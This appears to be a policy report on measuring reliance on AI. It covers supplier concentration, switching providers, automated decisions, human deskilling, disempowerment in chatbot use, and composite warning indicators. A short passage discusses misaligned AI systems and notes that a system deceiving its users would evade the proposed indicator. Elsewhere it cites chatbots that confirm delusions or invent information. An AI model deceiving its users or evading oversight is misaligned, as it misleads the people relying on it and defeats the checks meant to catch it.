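Providers that look separate may rely on the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, computing infrastructure such as cloud services, training data, pre-trained models and applications. A hospital knows who sold it an application and may know which model the application runs on, but it is much less likely to know which company's data center processes its requests.

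Suppose the first and third model providers in the example above rent computers from the same cloud company, while the second uses another. Suppose also that both cloud companies buy all their AI chips from one supplier.

| Layer | Shares of AI use | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Cloud | 70%, 30% | 0.58 | 1.7 |
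| Chips | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

A hospital that uses the first provider and keeps the third as a backup would lose both if their shared cloud company failed. Data on the model market alone would not show this risk. A model provider may spread its work over several clouds, which would make the risk smaller than in the table, but users have little chance of finding out whether it does.

Failures in different layers also take effect at different speeds. A cloud outage can stop AI services within minutes. If a chip supplier stopped delivering, chips already in use would keep working and shortages would develop over months, although a fault in a widely used chip could cause harm sooner. The board considers chips the most concentrated part of the chain, but an authority worried about sudden interruptions should probably give more weight to the cloud.

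Some cloud companies also develop models and sell office software with AI built in. Such a company appears as three suppliers in three separate statistics, though one bankruptcy or cyberattack could affect all three services. The board therefore suggests counting the critical services that rely on closely connected providers as well as those that rely on a single one. It says these indirect relationships are among the hardest things to assess. Authorities have mainly asked financial firms about them, and surveys generally leave out the AI providers. Since a few companies supply much of the market, requiring them to name their cloud and chip suppliers would probably yield better data than asking hundreds of customers, who would have to guess.

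### Substitutability

High concentration is less dangerous if users can switch quickly to another provider. The easiest source of evidence on this is public rankings of AI models, which compare cost and performance and are updated often. These rankings can show that a second model would do a task about as well as the first, but not how quickly a hospital could start using it. Hospital staff would have to connect the new model to patient records, check its answers and perhaps negotiate a contract.

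Estimates of the time and cost of switching would be more useful. The Financial Stability Board recommends them but found little evidence that authorities were studying substitutability in depth. An authority could get figures by requiring essential organizations to rehearse switching. For instance, a hospital could disconnect from its AI provider for one day a year and record how long its backup takes to restore 75 percent of normal service. A rehearsal takes money and patience, but the result would be harder to embellish than a manager's estimate.

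One hospital's successful rehearsal does not mean that every hospital could switch providers on the same day. In the example with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, if the largest provider failed, the other two would face twice their normal load. Without spare computers, their services might slow or stop too. The outage of September 3, 2026, affected four leading AI services together, so a firm that relied on one of them as backup for another might have had neither.

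Substitutes from the same country may also become unavailable together because of a legal order. In June 2026 an American export-control directive covered two advanced AI models, and their provider suspended access, abruptly cutting off users in Europe. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, described the case in a speech reported by The Brussels Times. Europeans regained access to one model after several weeks, while the other remained limited to organizations that the American administration had vetted. Other American providers could still serve European customers. Had the directive covered them too, a European firm with three American suppliers would have been no safer than a firm with one. The Financial Stability Board's list therefore includes exposure to AI services from particular countries, and an authority can calculate the concentration index by country as well as by company.

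Models with downloadable weights offer some protection, because a firm can store a copy and run it on its own computers. The provider then can't withdraw or change that copy. The firm still needs suitable chips and people who can operate the system, so a downloaded file that nobody has tested should not count as a substitute. Tools that carry out long tasks across a company's software increase dependence, because they take more work to replace as they connect to more programs.

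### Automated decisions

A user with several interchangeable providers can still depend on AI if no person takes part in the decisions. The 2026 British survey asked firms how much freedom they give AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The table covers the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, and a firm can appear in more than one row.

| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of firms |
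|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The last figure represents about two firms, so one or two more would change it greatly. The second row matters at least as much, because an agent that acts within predefined rules may take thousands of actions that no person looks at. Whether this is harmless depends on the rules. Firms remain cautious about the most sensitive tasks. At most 9 percent used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers. Lagarde cited another 2026 survey, in which 5 percent of asset managers gave AI at least partial autonomy over investment recommendations or trades.

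AI developers have a different source of data on automation, because they can see what users ask their models to do. Anthropic publishes an index based on conversations with its chatbot. According to EconoTimes, Weistroffer uses it to show that automation rose from 27 percent of task-oriented interactions in January 2025 to 39 percent that August. Automation here means that people hand over a task instead of working on it with the model. The August figure was 15 months old when the ECB published the study in November 2026. It also covers only one company's users, and it counts a student who hands over an essay the same as an official who hands over a benefit decision. Developers could publish such data every week, but they choose what to release and how to classify it.

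Both kinds of data record who formally makes a decision, which may not be who makes it in practice. Suppose a benefits officer reviews 100 AI recommendations a day and used to reject five of them, but now rejects none. A survey that records only whether a human signs off would show no change. The rejection rate would show the change, but the AI system may have improved, or the officer may have stopped reading. The rate is easy to collect and worth having, but interpreting it requires knowing whether the officer still has the skill and time to spot a mistake.

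### Shared behavior and misaligned systems

Automation is also dangerous when many systems react in the same way. If 30 investment firms used AI models trained on similar data, the models might all sell the same bonds on the same morning and cause a price drop that none of the firms expected. The Financial Stability Board says that no direct indicator of such AI-driven correlations is available. A direct indicator would measure how the models interact, or how they respond together in a stress test.

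The board's proxies are the number of firms using each common model, the autonomy of trading systems, and statistical links between AI use and price movements. Each is open to other explanations. Prices fell together long before AI existed, and firms with the same model may give it different instructions and goals. The board also notes that there is still little evidence that AI has made markets move together. Some researchers look for an effect by studying trading during ChatGPT outages. The authorities that ask firms about this mostly have them rank it against other risks, which measures opinion more than behavior.

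The board offers even less on misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose aims, outputs or decisions depart from what their developers or users intended. It finds it hard to identify any specific indicator for them, but suggests a partial one, the share of critical AI systems that firms have not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. A bank that knew one of its systems broke the law would presumably repair it or switch it off. The indicator would therefore largely cover problems that firms had already found, and a system that successfully misled its users would be counted as safe.

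## What can be measured about the loss of human skill and influence?

A hospital can list all its AI tools and their suppliers without knowing whether its doctors could still do the work unaided. To find out, someone has to take the tools away and measure performance without them. Researchers have done this with doctors, programmers and students, mostly in small groups and over short periods.

### Doctors before and after AI

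In late 2021, four endoscopy centers in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after.

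If exposure to AI caused the whole fall, experienced specialists lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. Zhou gives several reasons to doubt that it did. The patients differed between the two periods, and it is unclear whether they were randomly assigned to unaided examinations after the system arrived. Budzyń and colleagues also did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. However, the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. After adjustment for such differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

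In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
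| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI system than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other examinations, and that the effect may fade once people go back to working alone. If so, the Polish design is more useful for estimating how doctors would perform in an outage, which interrupts their use of AI, and the Norwegian one for estimating whether they recover afterward.

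The Norwegian results don't rule out a real loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and therefore had little reason to lose skill. The margin of error for this group also includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that training with AI improved doctors' later independent work, but they studied only six people. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the effect.

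A health authority could turn this into a regular indicator, since Norway already records colonoscopies in a national registry. It would need some examinations without AI every quarter. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent with 80 percent reliability requires about 820 such examinations in each period, which is feasible for a region but not for a single doctor.

Care can improve even as doctors' unaided detection falls. In 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. Patients may therefore be safer while the system works but less safe when it fails. Similarly, mortgages that let more families buy homes can also leave banks more fragile.

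### Programmers and students

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to correct an AI system.

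Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent, while four who let it write all their code averaged 39 percent. But the programmers chose their own approach, and those who asked conceptual questions may already have been keener to learn.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), online participants solved fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant, which was removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 percent of those three and the control group 74 percent. This comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by asking the assistant. A second experiment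 tested everyone before the assistant was available, and the difference shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst.

A session of about 15 minutes can hardly have erased what people learned about fractions at school. They may have had less practice that day, or seen little reason to try once the help was gone, because their pay did not depend on their answers.

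In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored higher on a test taken without it, both immediately and a week later. The gains faded among the few who had AI write for them.

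| Unaided test | After working with AI | After working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on a new software library (Shen and Tamkin) | 50% | 67% |
| Fractions, first experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment (Liu and colleagues) | 71% | 77% |
| Unfamiliar topic, same day (Contractor and Reyes) | 63.5% | 56.3% |
| Unfamiliar topic, one week later (Contractor and Reyes) | 53.9% | 50.0% |

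Differences in study time may partly explain why the results differ. In the essay experiment, both groups studied for the same time on average. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the 26 students without AI remembered more than the 29 with it, but the group without AI also worked for 24 minutes rather than 16. Students who use AI to finish early will probably not learn the same amount as those who use it to understand more in the same time.

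Most of these experiments also measure whether people acquire a new skill, while the Polish study concerns one that doctors already had. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) calls the first "formation" and the second "stock". If AI slows formation, a hospital may notice nothing until its older doctors retire, whereas a loss of skill among doctors already at work would show at the next AI outage.

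Fan considers a trial with about 1,000 high-school students among the strongest evidence. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than the control group on practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. Fan still concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. The studies that measure unaided skill are small, and the datasets with millions of conversations don't record what users can do alone.

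### Turning skill tests into an indicator

The quantity to track is simple to write down. If K₀ is what people can do unaided at the start of a period and K₁ what they can do unaided at the end, then

change in skill = K₁ − K₀

People's work with AI is not a reliable measure of their skill without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants systematically performed better with AI than they did later without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of the competitive programming site Codeforces, makes the related point that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but gain different amounts of skill.

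Fan describes an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, students' scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests. A ministry that saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were improving. The gap between the two scores is a promising indicator because many schools already have both sets of marks. However, it could also widen for a less worrying reason, such as students copying homework they already understood.

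Tests of people's skill without AI need supervision. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after stricter instructions. The researchers solved the problem by changing platforms and recording participants' screens.

An authority also has to decide which skills are worth testing. A skill belongs in a measure of AI dependence if people would need it to keep an important function going or to notice that the AI system was wrong. This excludes many skills, including most of those office workers use to format documents. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, mention people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. That loss harms few drivers, but it is serious for a ship's officer whose satellite signal fails.

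### Handing over judgment

People can keep their skills and still let an AI system decide for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

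A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The table shows the moderate and severe ratings, along with a separate rating for reliance.

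| Rating | Moderate | Severe | Conversations analyzed at these levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | AI supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | AI confirms delusions or invents information | 7,200 |
| Value judgment distortion | User regularly asks AI what is right or wrong | User systematically leaves moral judgment to AI | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | User regularly delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions across areas of life | 13,172 |
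| Reliance and dependency | User has difficulty functioning without AI | User cannot function without AI | 3,850 |

If these are all the moderate and severe cases in the sample, each kind made up between 0.3 and 0.9 percent of conversations. Severe reality distortion occurred in only 0.076 percent (about one in 1,300), and severe cases of the other two kinds occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate or severe distortion of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent, and was below 1 percent in those about software development.

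The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that AI had drafted and they had sent. They found that users had acted on a distorted view of reality in 0.048 percent of conversations, and had taken actions they regretted or that were similarly distorted in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

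Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics cannot explain the whole increase.

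The paper does not attribute the rise to any one cause. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharpest increase, but the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people who give ratings may also have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about simple failures, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings even if nobody's behavior has changed. An authority using this series as an indicator might mistake better software for growing dependence.

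Asking for advice is often sensible, and the researchers accept that deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. A widow who asks Claude how to word a letter to her landlord may end up with more control over her affairs than before. The researchers also counted conversations rather than people and did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so ten troubled conversations could come from ten users or from one.

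User satisfaction would be a poor early-warning indicator. Borrowers are usually pleased with their loans during a housing boom, and conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Only conversations in which users had visibly acted against their own values got a smaller share.

### Noticing when AI is wrong

A benefits officer who no longer rejects any AI recommendations may be getting better ones or may have stopped checking them. The second case is overreliance, which Shen and Tamkin describe as human decisions that follow a model's mistakes. To tell the cases apart, an agency needs recommendations that it already knows to be right or wrong:

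overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown

underreliance rate = correct recommendations rejected ÷ correct recommendations shown

The agency could add 20 wrong recommendations to a month's work and withdraw them before they reach a claimant. If the officer accepts two, the overreliance rate is 10 percent and the low rejection rate is probably good news. If the officer accepts 16, the rate is 80 percent. The second formula is necessary because an officer who rejected every recommendation would have an overreliance rate of zero but would be useless. Airports use a similar method when they add fake images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check.

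Surveys are cheaper but measure something else. Shen and Tamkin cite two from 2025. In one, knowledge workers reported less mental effort and confidence when they used generative AI, and in the other, frequent users showed weaker critical thinking. Neither can establish that AI was the cause. Less effort may also be harmless, since people use tools mainly to save effort. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, cites 2024 research that found workers may not notice the skills they are losing.

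Staff who know about planted errors may become more alert, and an agency will tend to plant errors it has already thought of. A low overreliance rate therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone would notice a new kind of mistake, such as one introduced by a later update.

### Influence over institutions

An official may be skilled and alert but have no power to change what an AI system does. Measures of this third kind of loss are the least developed, partly because permanent disempowerment is hard to define as a target event. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures. The table lists the main ones, the data available for each, and a harmless reason each might rise.

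| Proposed measure | Data in 2026 | Harmless reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output | No separate category in national accounts, which divide income between labor and capital | AI makes new products that people want and can refuse |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Scattered surveys, mostly of financial firms | Firms reclassify routine choices as major ones |
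| Spending by AI systems without supervision | No regular statistics; payment records don't show whether a person approved | Software reorders printer paper within a fixed budget |
| Complexity of legislation | Countable in published laws going back decades | New technologies and markets need detailed rules |
| Share of widely read or watched content made mainly by AI | Estimates from detection software, with errors | More translations and subtitles |

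Legislative complexity is the only measure with a record long enough to estimate a trend like the one used to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap. An analyst could count the words, cross-references and exceptions in every law since 1980. Kulveit and colleagues propose legislative complexity as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the rules they live under. But laws were growing longer well before anyone drafted them with AI, and chatbots may now make them easier for citizens to follow, so the measure could rise even as public understanding improves.

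AI's share of output could mislead in the other direction, by understating dependence. Suppose the price of processing an insurance claim with AI falls by 90 percent and insurers process four times as many claims this way. Their spending on AI and its contribution to this measure would fall by 60 percent, although they would depend on AI more than before. Counting the claims processed with AI would avoid the problem.

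The British survey of financial firms is the closest thing to a regular source of data on corporate decisions and spending. Its questions cover how freely firms' AI agents act and whether they make payments, but not how much money the agents can spend. A central bank could ask firms for the largest sum an AI system may commit without approval, and for the total that AI systems commit this way each quarter. Firms should have both figures in their records, since someone has to set the limits.

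Kulveit and colleagues do not specify what level of any of these measures would be dangerous. Any threshold would be a guess, because there are no past crises of this kind to learn from.

The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social systems, along with recent news on the subject. It starts from the idea of gradual disempowerment and warns of societies that run efficiently but "no longer for human ends". Collecting the metrics in one place is useful because they are otherwise scattered across surveys and company reports. But a rise in them doesn't necessarily show a loss of human influence. AI's influence can grow without people losing any, for example when translation software lets immigrants speak at a council meeting for the first time. News coverage is even weaker evidence because it depends on journalists' interest as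 well as events.

### Fewer people in call centers

Employment figures are a convenient proxy for fallback capacity because they are published often, go back many years and are available for most countries. If companies dismiss the people who used to do a job, fewer are left to take over when the AI system fails. Call centers are a good test because AI can change how many people they need. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI assistants helped call center workers resolve 15 percent more issues on average. At that rate, a company could resolve the same number with about 13 percent fewer people.

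However, a workforce can shrink in one country for another reason. If call centers in Britain shrink by 5 percent while those in the Philippines grow, companies may be moving work to a cheaper country, as many manufacturers did. People who know the job would still be available, though not in Britain.

Even a worldwide fall in employment would not settle whether fallback capacity has shrunk. The relevant ratio is

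fallback coverage = inquiries staff could answer without AI ÷ inquiries received

If a company has 1,000 agents who can each handle 50 inquiries a day and cuts 5 percent of them, the rest can handle 47,500. If it still receives 50,000 inquiries a day, its coverage, the share the agents could handle without AI, is 95 percent, and an AI outage would mean somewhat longer waits. If instant answers encourage people to ask more and inquiries double to 100,000, coverage falls to 47.5 percent with the same job losses. If customers instead solve half of their problems on a better website, inquiries fall to 25,000 and coverage rises to 190 percent. An authority can therefore learn little from employment figures until it also knows the number of inquiries and has checked that the agents can handle the ones AI now takes.

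Former agents are a partial reserve. Many could probably answer calls again after a few days of training, but not on the morning of an outage, and each year fewer would know the products. A 5 percent decline would look more like ordinary change than a dangerous loss, because whole industries have shrunk much further without a crisis.

The age of the workforce may be more informative than its size. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites payroll data from Stanford's AI Index, in which employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12 percent. Fallback capacity may have risen for now, since firms still have their experienced developers. The paper forecasts that the effects of the decline in junior employment will appear around 2030 to 2035, when today's beginners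 would normally take on senior work. The decline would therefore give about as much advance warning as a good early-warning indicator should. But firms also hire fewer beginners when money is tight or after they have hired too many, and they usually start again later. If junior hiring stays low once software firms are expanding, these temporary explanations become much less plausible.

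## How could these measures be combined into one indicator?

### AI use minus its trend

The most direct way to copy the credit-to-GDP gap would be to take the share of firms that use AI and subtract its long-run trend. Most series on AI use are too short for this, at about four years. Beltran and colleagues discard all signals from the first ten years of each country's credit data, and by that rule a series that began in 2022 would give its first usable signal in 2032. Detken, Fahr and Lang (2018) point out in *Predicting the likelihood and severity of financial crises over the medium term* that the gap is less reliable even with 10 to 15 years of credit data.

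Waiting for more data would not help much because, as Detken and colleagues note, the longer a boom lasts, the more of it ends up in the trend. AI use has been rising since measurement began, so its trend would be made up entirely of the boom. In the British surveys, 58 percent of financial firms used AI in 2022, 75 percent in 2024 and 86 percent in 2026. With only three readings, a trend smoothed as heavily as the one for credit is practically a straight line, and the best-fitting line reaches 87 percent in 2026. The gap that year would be minus 1 point, slightly below normal, even though AI use was at its highest.

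An authority could drop the trend and use the change over two years, which needs much less data. Detken and colleagues found that two- and three-year changes in credit ratios tended to predict European crises better than gaps did. But the British figure rose by 17 points in the first two years and by 11 in the next two, so this indicator would have fallen as well. It must also approach zero as adoption nears 100 percent.

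There is also no good reason to treat fast growth in AI use as a danger sign. Subtracting a trend makes sense if harmless growth is slow and dangerous growth is fast. The history of banking crises gives some support for that assumption about credit, but there is no comparable evidence for AI. A hospital that introduces an AI scribe within six months and keeps its typists is far above the trend but quite safe. Another hospital might adopt the scribe over 15 years, lose its typists as they retire, and become dependent on AI without ever leaving the trend. People also adopt useful technologies quickly, so the indicator would produce the largest false alarms for the most useful products.

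### Unbacked reliance

An alternative is to measure reliance together with the thing that makes it dangerous, the lack of a fallback. The following formula is an illustration, not an established indicator:

unbacked reliance = share of important functions run by AI × share of those functions with no tested fallback

| | Functions run by AI | Of these, with a tested fallback | Unbacked reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
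| Starting point | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Some years later | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| The same growth, with fallbacks kept up | 50% | 92% | 4% |

Between the first and second rows, reliance grows 2.5-fold but unbacked reliance grows fivefold, because the share of functions without a fallback doubles from 20 to 40 percent. An official who watched only adoption would underestimate the change by half. In the third row, AI use grows just as much but unbacked reliance does not increase, so successful adoption does not by itself raise the measure.

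The result depends on what counts as an important function and a tested fallback. The authority would have to fix the list of functions in advance. It might count a fallback as tested if, in a rehearsal within the past year, staff or a second system restored at least 75 percent of normal service without the usual AI system. The simple formula also weights every function equally, so paying pensions would count as much as issuing parking permits. Weighting functions by the number of people who need them would be better, though it requires a judgment about whose needs count.

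Unbacked reliance fits only one of the possible target events, the interruption of AI services. For common errors, an authority would measure whether staff fail to notice mistakes instead of whether a fallback is missing, for example by using the share of AI-run functions whose staff accept most planted errors. Neither version measures gradual disempowerment.

### Adding provider concentration

Suppose unbacked reliance is 20 percent. If a single provider runs all the affected functions, its failure stops 20 percent of all important functions, compared with 2 percent if ten providers run equal shares and one fails.

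An authority could therefore require two conditions for a signal, as economists do when they combine debt with property prices. The signal might come on when unbacked reliance is above 10 percent and the largest provider runs more than 40 percent of the unbacked functions, though both thresholds are guesses. Both conditions should hold at the same time because concentration, unlike property prices before a banking crisis, has no obvious reason to fall before an AI outage.

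The second condition could also be falsely reassuring, because separate providers can fail together, as they did in the September 2026 outage. A very high level of unbacked reliance, say 30 percent, should probably trigger the signal regardless of concentration.

### Average, product or thresholds

The table applies four ways of combining measures to three hypothetical sectors.

| | Payments | Hospitals | Courts |
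|---|---|---|---|
| Functions run by AI | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Of these, without a tested fallback | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Largest provider's share | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **Average of the three** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Product of the three** | 4.8% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| **Joint threshold (all above 40%)** | off | on | off |
| **Number of measures above 40%** | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Unlike the average, the product distinguishes between the sectors, reflecting that the courts hardly use AI and that the payment system has a fallback for nearly everything. The product is also roughly the share of a sector's important functions that would stop, with nothing to replace them, if the largest provider failed, whereas the average has no such plain meaning. The Financial Stability Board gives a reason for preferring the product when it notes that criticality, concentration and poor substitutability do not necessarily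 pose systemic risks individually, but that their interaction could when a service fails.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008) treats this as a question of how far a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another. In an average, it always does so at the same rate, while multiplying makes the rate depend on the scores. Multiplying suits a fallback, which can prevent nearly all the harm of an outage by itself, but it would be a mistake for separate dangers. For example, a hospital with perfect fallbacks would have zero risk of interruption, and multiplying that by its risk of common error would give zero even if the hospital overlooked every error its AI system made. The two risks need separate indicators, with a warning if either is high.

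Products are also more sensitive to bad data. If payment firms have overstated their fallbacks and the true share without one is 20 percent rather than 10, the product doubles from 4.8 to 9.6 percent, while the average rises only from 50 to 53 percent.

With a joint threshold, small errors matter little except near the threshold, where a change from 39 to 41 percent switches the signal on. Counting the measures above their thresholds gives a more gradual warning, but treats 41 percent and 90 percent alike. Ferrari and Pirovano (2015), in *Early warning indicators for banking crises*, use graded zones instead. An indicator leaves the normal zone when it rises clearly above the average recorded in quiet periods and in countries that escaped a crisis. It enters the danger zone when it comes close to the average recorded before past crises. An authority could calculate the first boundary for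 AI dependence, since all its data come from quiet periods, but it could not calculate the second until several crises had occurred. Even the first would be of little use for a measure that grows every year, because the latest value would nearly always be above the normal zone.

### Where the weights come from

The best-performing financial composites take their weights from past crises. Detken and colleagues combined six measures for the European Central Bank. They labeled quarters that fell between five and 12 quarters before a crisis as 1 and all remaining quarters as 0, then used a regression to find the combination of measures that best matched these labels. The two-year change in bank credit relative to output got a weight of 36 percent, the current account 20 percent, and share prices and house prices relative to income 17 percent each. The debt service ratio and the growth of total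 credit got 5 percent each, probably because they largely duplicate the information in bank credit.

After adding a measure of risks from abroad, Detken and colleagues got an AUC of about 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the credit-to-GDP gap. This result was in-sample, but the domestic part also did well in a simulated real-time test from 2000 onward, with a relative usefulness of 0.52. In *Anticipating the bust*, Lang, Izzo and colleagues likewise report that it gave better warnings than the gap in euro area countries.

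This method can't be used for AI dependence, because every quarter so far would get a 0, leaving the regression no variation to explain. Even in finance, crises are so rare that Detken and colleagues had to use the same weights for every country.

The measures can be weighted by how they correlate with one another, which requires no data on past crises. Principal components analysis, the usual technique, finds the combination of measures that captures most of the variation in the data. The OECD handbook warns that correlations need not reflect a measure's real influence, that small samples make the results unreliable, and that the technique gives little weight to measures that do not move with the rest. The last problem would be serious for AI dependence, because spending on AI, the number of AI tools and the share of staff who use them will mostly rise together and receive most of the weight.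 The share of functions that pass a fallback test matters most, but it may move on its own and so receive little weight.

The remaining option is to set the weights by judgment. The closest precedent is the score regulators use to identify the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* gives a weight of 20 percent to each of five categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. The score measures the harm a failure would cause, not its probability, so the committee didn't need a record of past failures to build it. Even so, banks with higher scores must hold more capital.

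Equal weights did not give the categories equal influence. A bank's score in each category is based on its share of the world total, measured in hundredths of a percent, and a few banks dominate services such as holding securities for clients. In 2013 the committee found that the category for hard-to-replace services had more effect than intended, and it capped scores there at 500 points. With the cap, the category can add at most 100 points to a bank's overall score, which is below the 130 that puts a bank on the list. Without the cap, a bank with 15 percent of the world total in that category would have got 300 points from it.

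Equal weighting can also mislead when one topic has more measures than another. If an authority averages five measures of AI adoption and one of fallback capacity, adoption gets 83 percent of the weight. The handbook suggests several ways to make judgment more explicit, such as having each expert distribute 100 points among the measures. This works for up to about a dozen measures, beyond which the task becomes too hard. People could examine and dispute the resulting weights in an AI composite, but the method would provide no evidence that the weights are right.

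### Putting measures on the same scale

Before averaging, the authority has to convert measures with different units, such as hours of switching time and percentages of firms. The common methods work poorly with a short series that keeps rising:

| Method | Problem for AI dependence |
|---|---|
| Ranking countries or sectors | If dependence doubles everywhere, no rank changes |
| Distance from the average, in standard deviations | Each new year moves the average, so old scores change |
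| Lowest value set to 0 and highest to 100 | The latest reading would usually be 100, whatever its level |
| Distance from a fixed reference | Someone has to choose the reference |

The bank score shares the first problem, because it measures each bank against the world total. If every bank became twice as hard to replace, no score would change. A fixed reference is the best choice for a warning about the whole system. For example, an authority that believed essential services could survive three days without AI could score a switching time of zero as 0 and one of 72 hours or more as 100. Unbacked reliance avoids the problem because both of its parts are percentages of functions, which always range from 0 to 100.

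### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose AI runs 70 percent of the important functions in hospitals, and 30 percent of those have no tested fallback. In benefit offices, the figures are 40 and 55 percent. An authority with money for one inspection program wants to know which sector is more dependent, so it takes a weighted average of each sector's two figures.

| Weight on reliance | Weight on missing fallbacks | Hospitals | Benefit offices |
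|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 54 | 46 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 47.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 46 | 49 |

The hospitals rank first unless the weight on reliance is below about 45 percent, and reasonable experts could easily disagree by enough to change that ranking. The product doesn't clearly separate the two either, since unbacked reliance is 21 percent in the hospitals and 22 percent in the benefit offices, a difference far smaller than the likely errors in the data.

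The OECD handbook recommends testing for such reversals before publishing a composite. An uncertainty analysis recalculates the composite many times with different weights, scales, data errors and ways of combining the measures, and gives the range of results. In this example, an analyst could draw both weights at random between 0 and 1 and rescale them to add up to 1, 10,000 times. The benefit offices would come first in about 42 percent of the draws, so the ranking is close to a toss-up. A sensitivity analysis then shows which of these factors contributes most to the spread in results.

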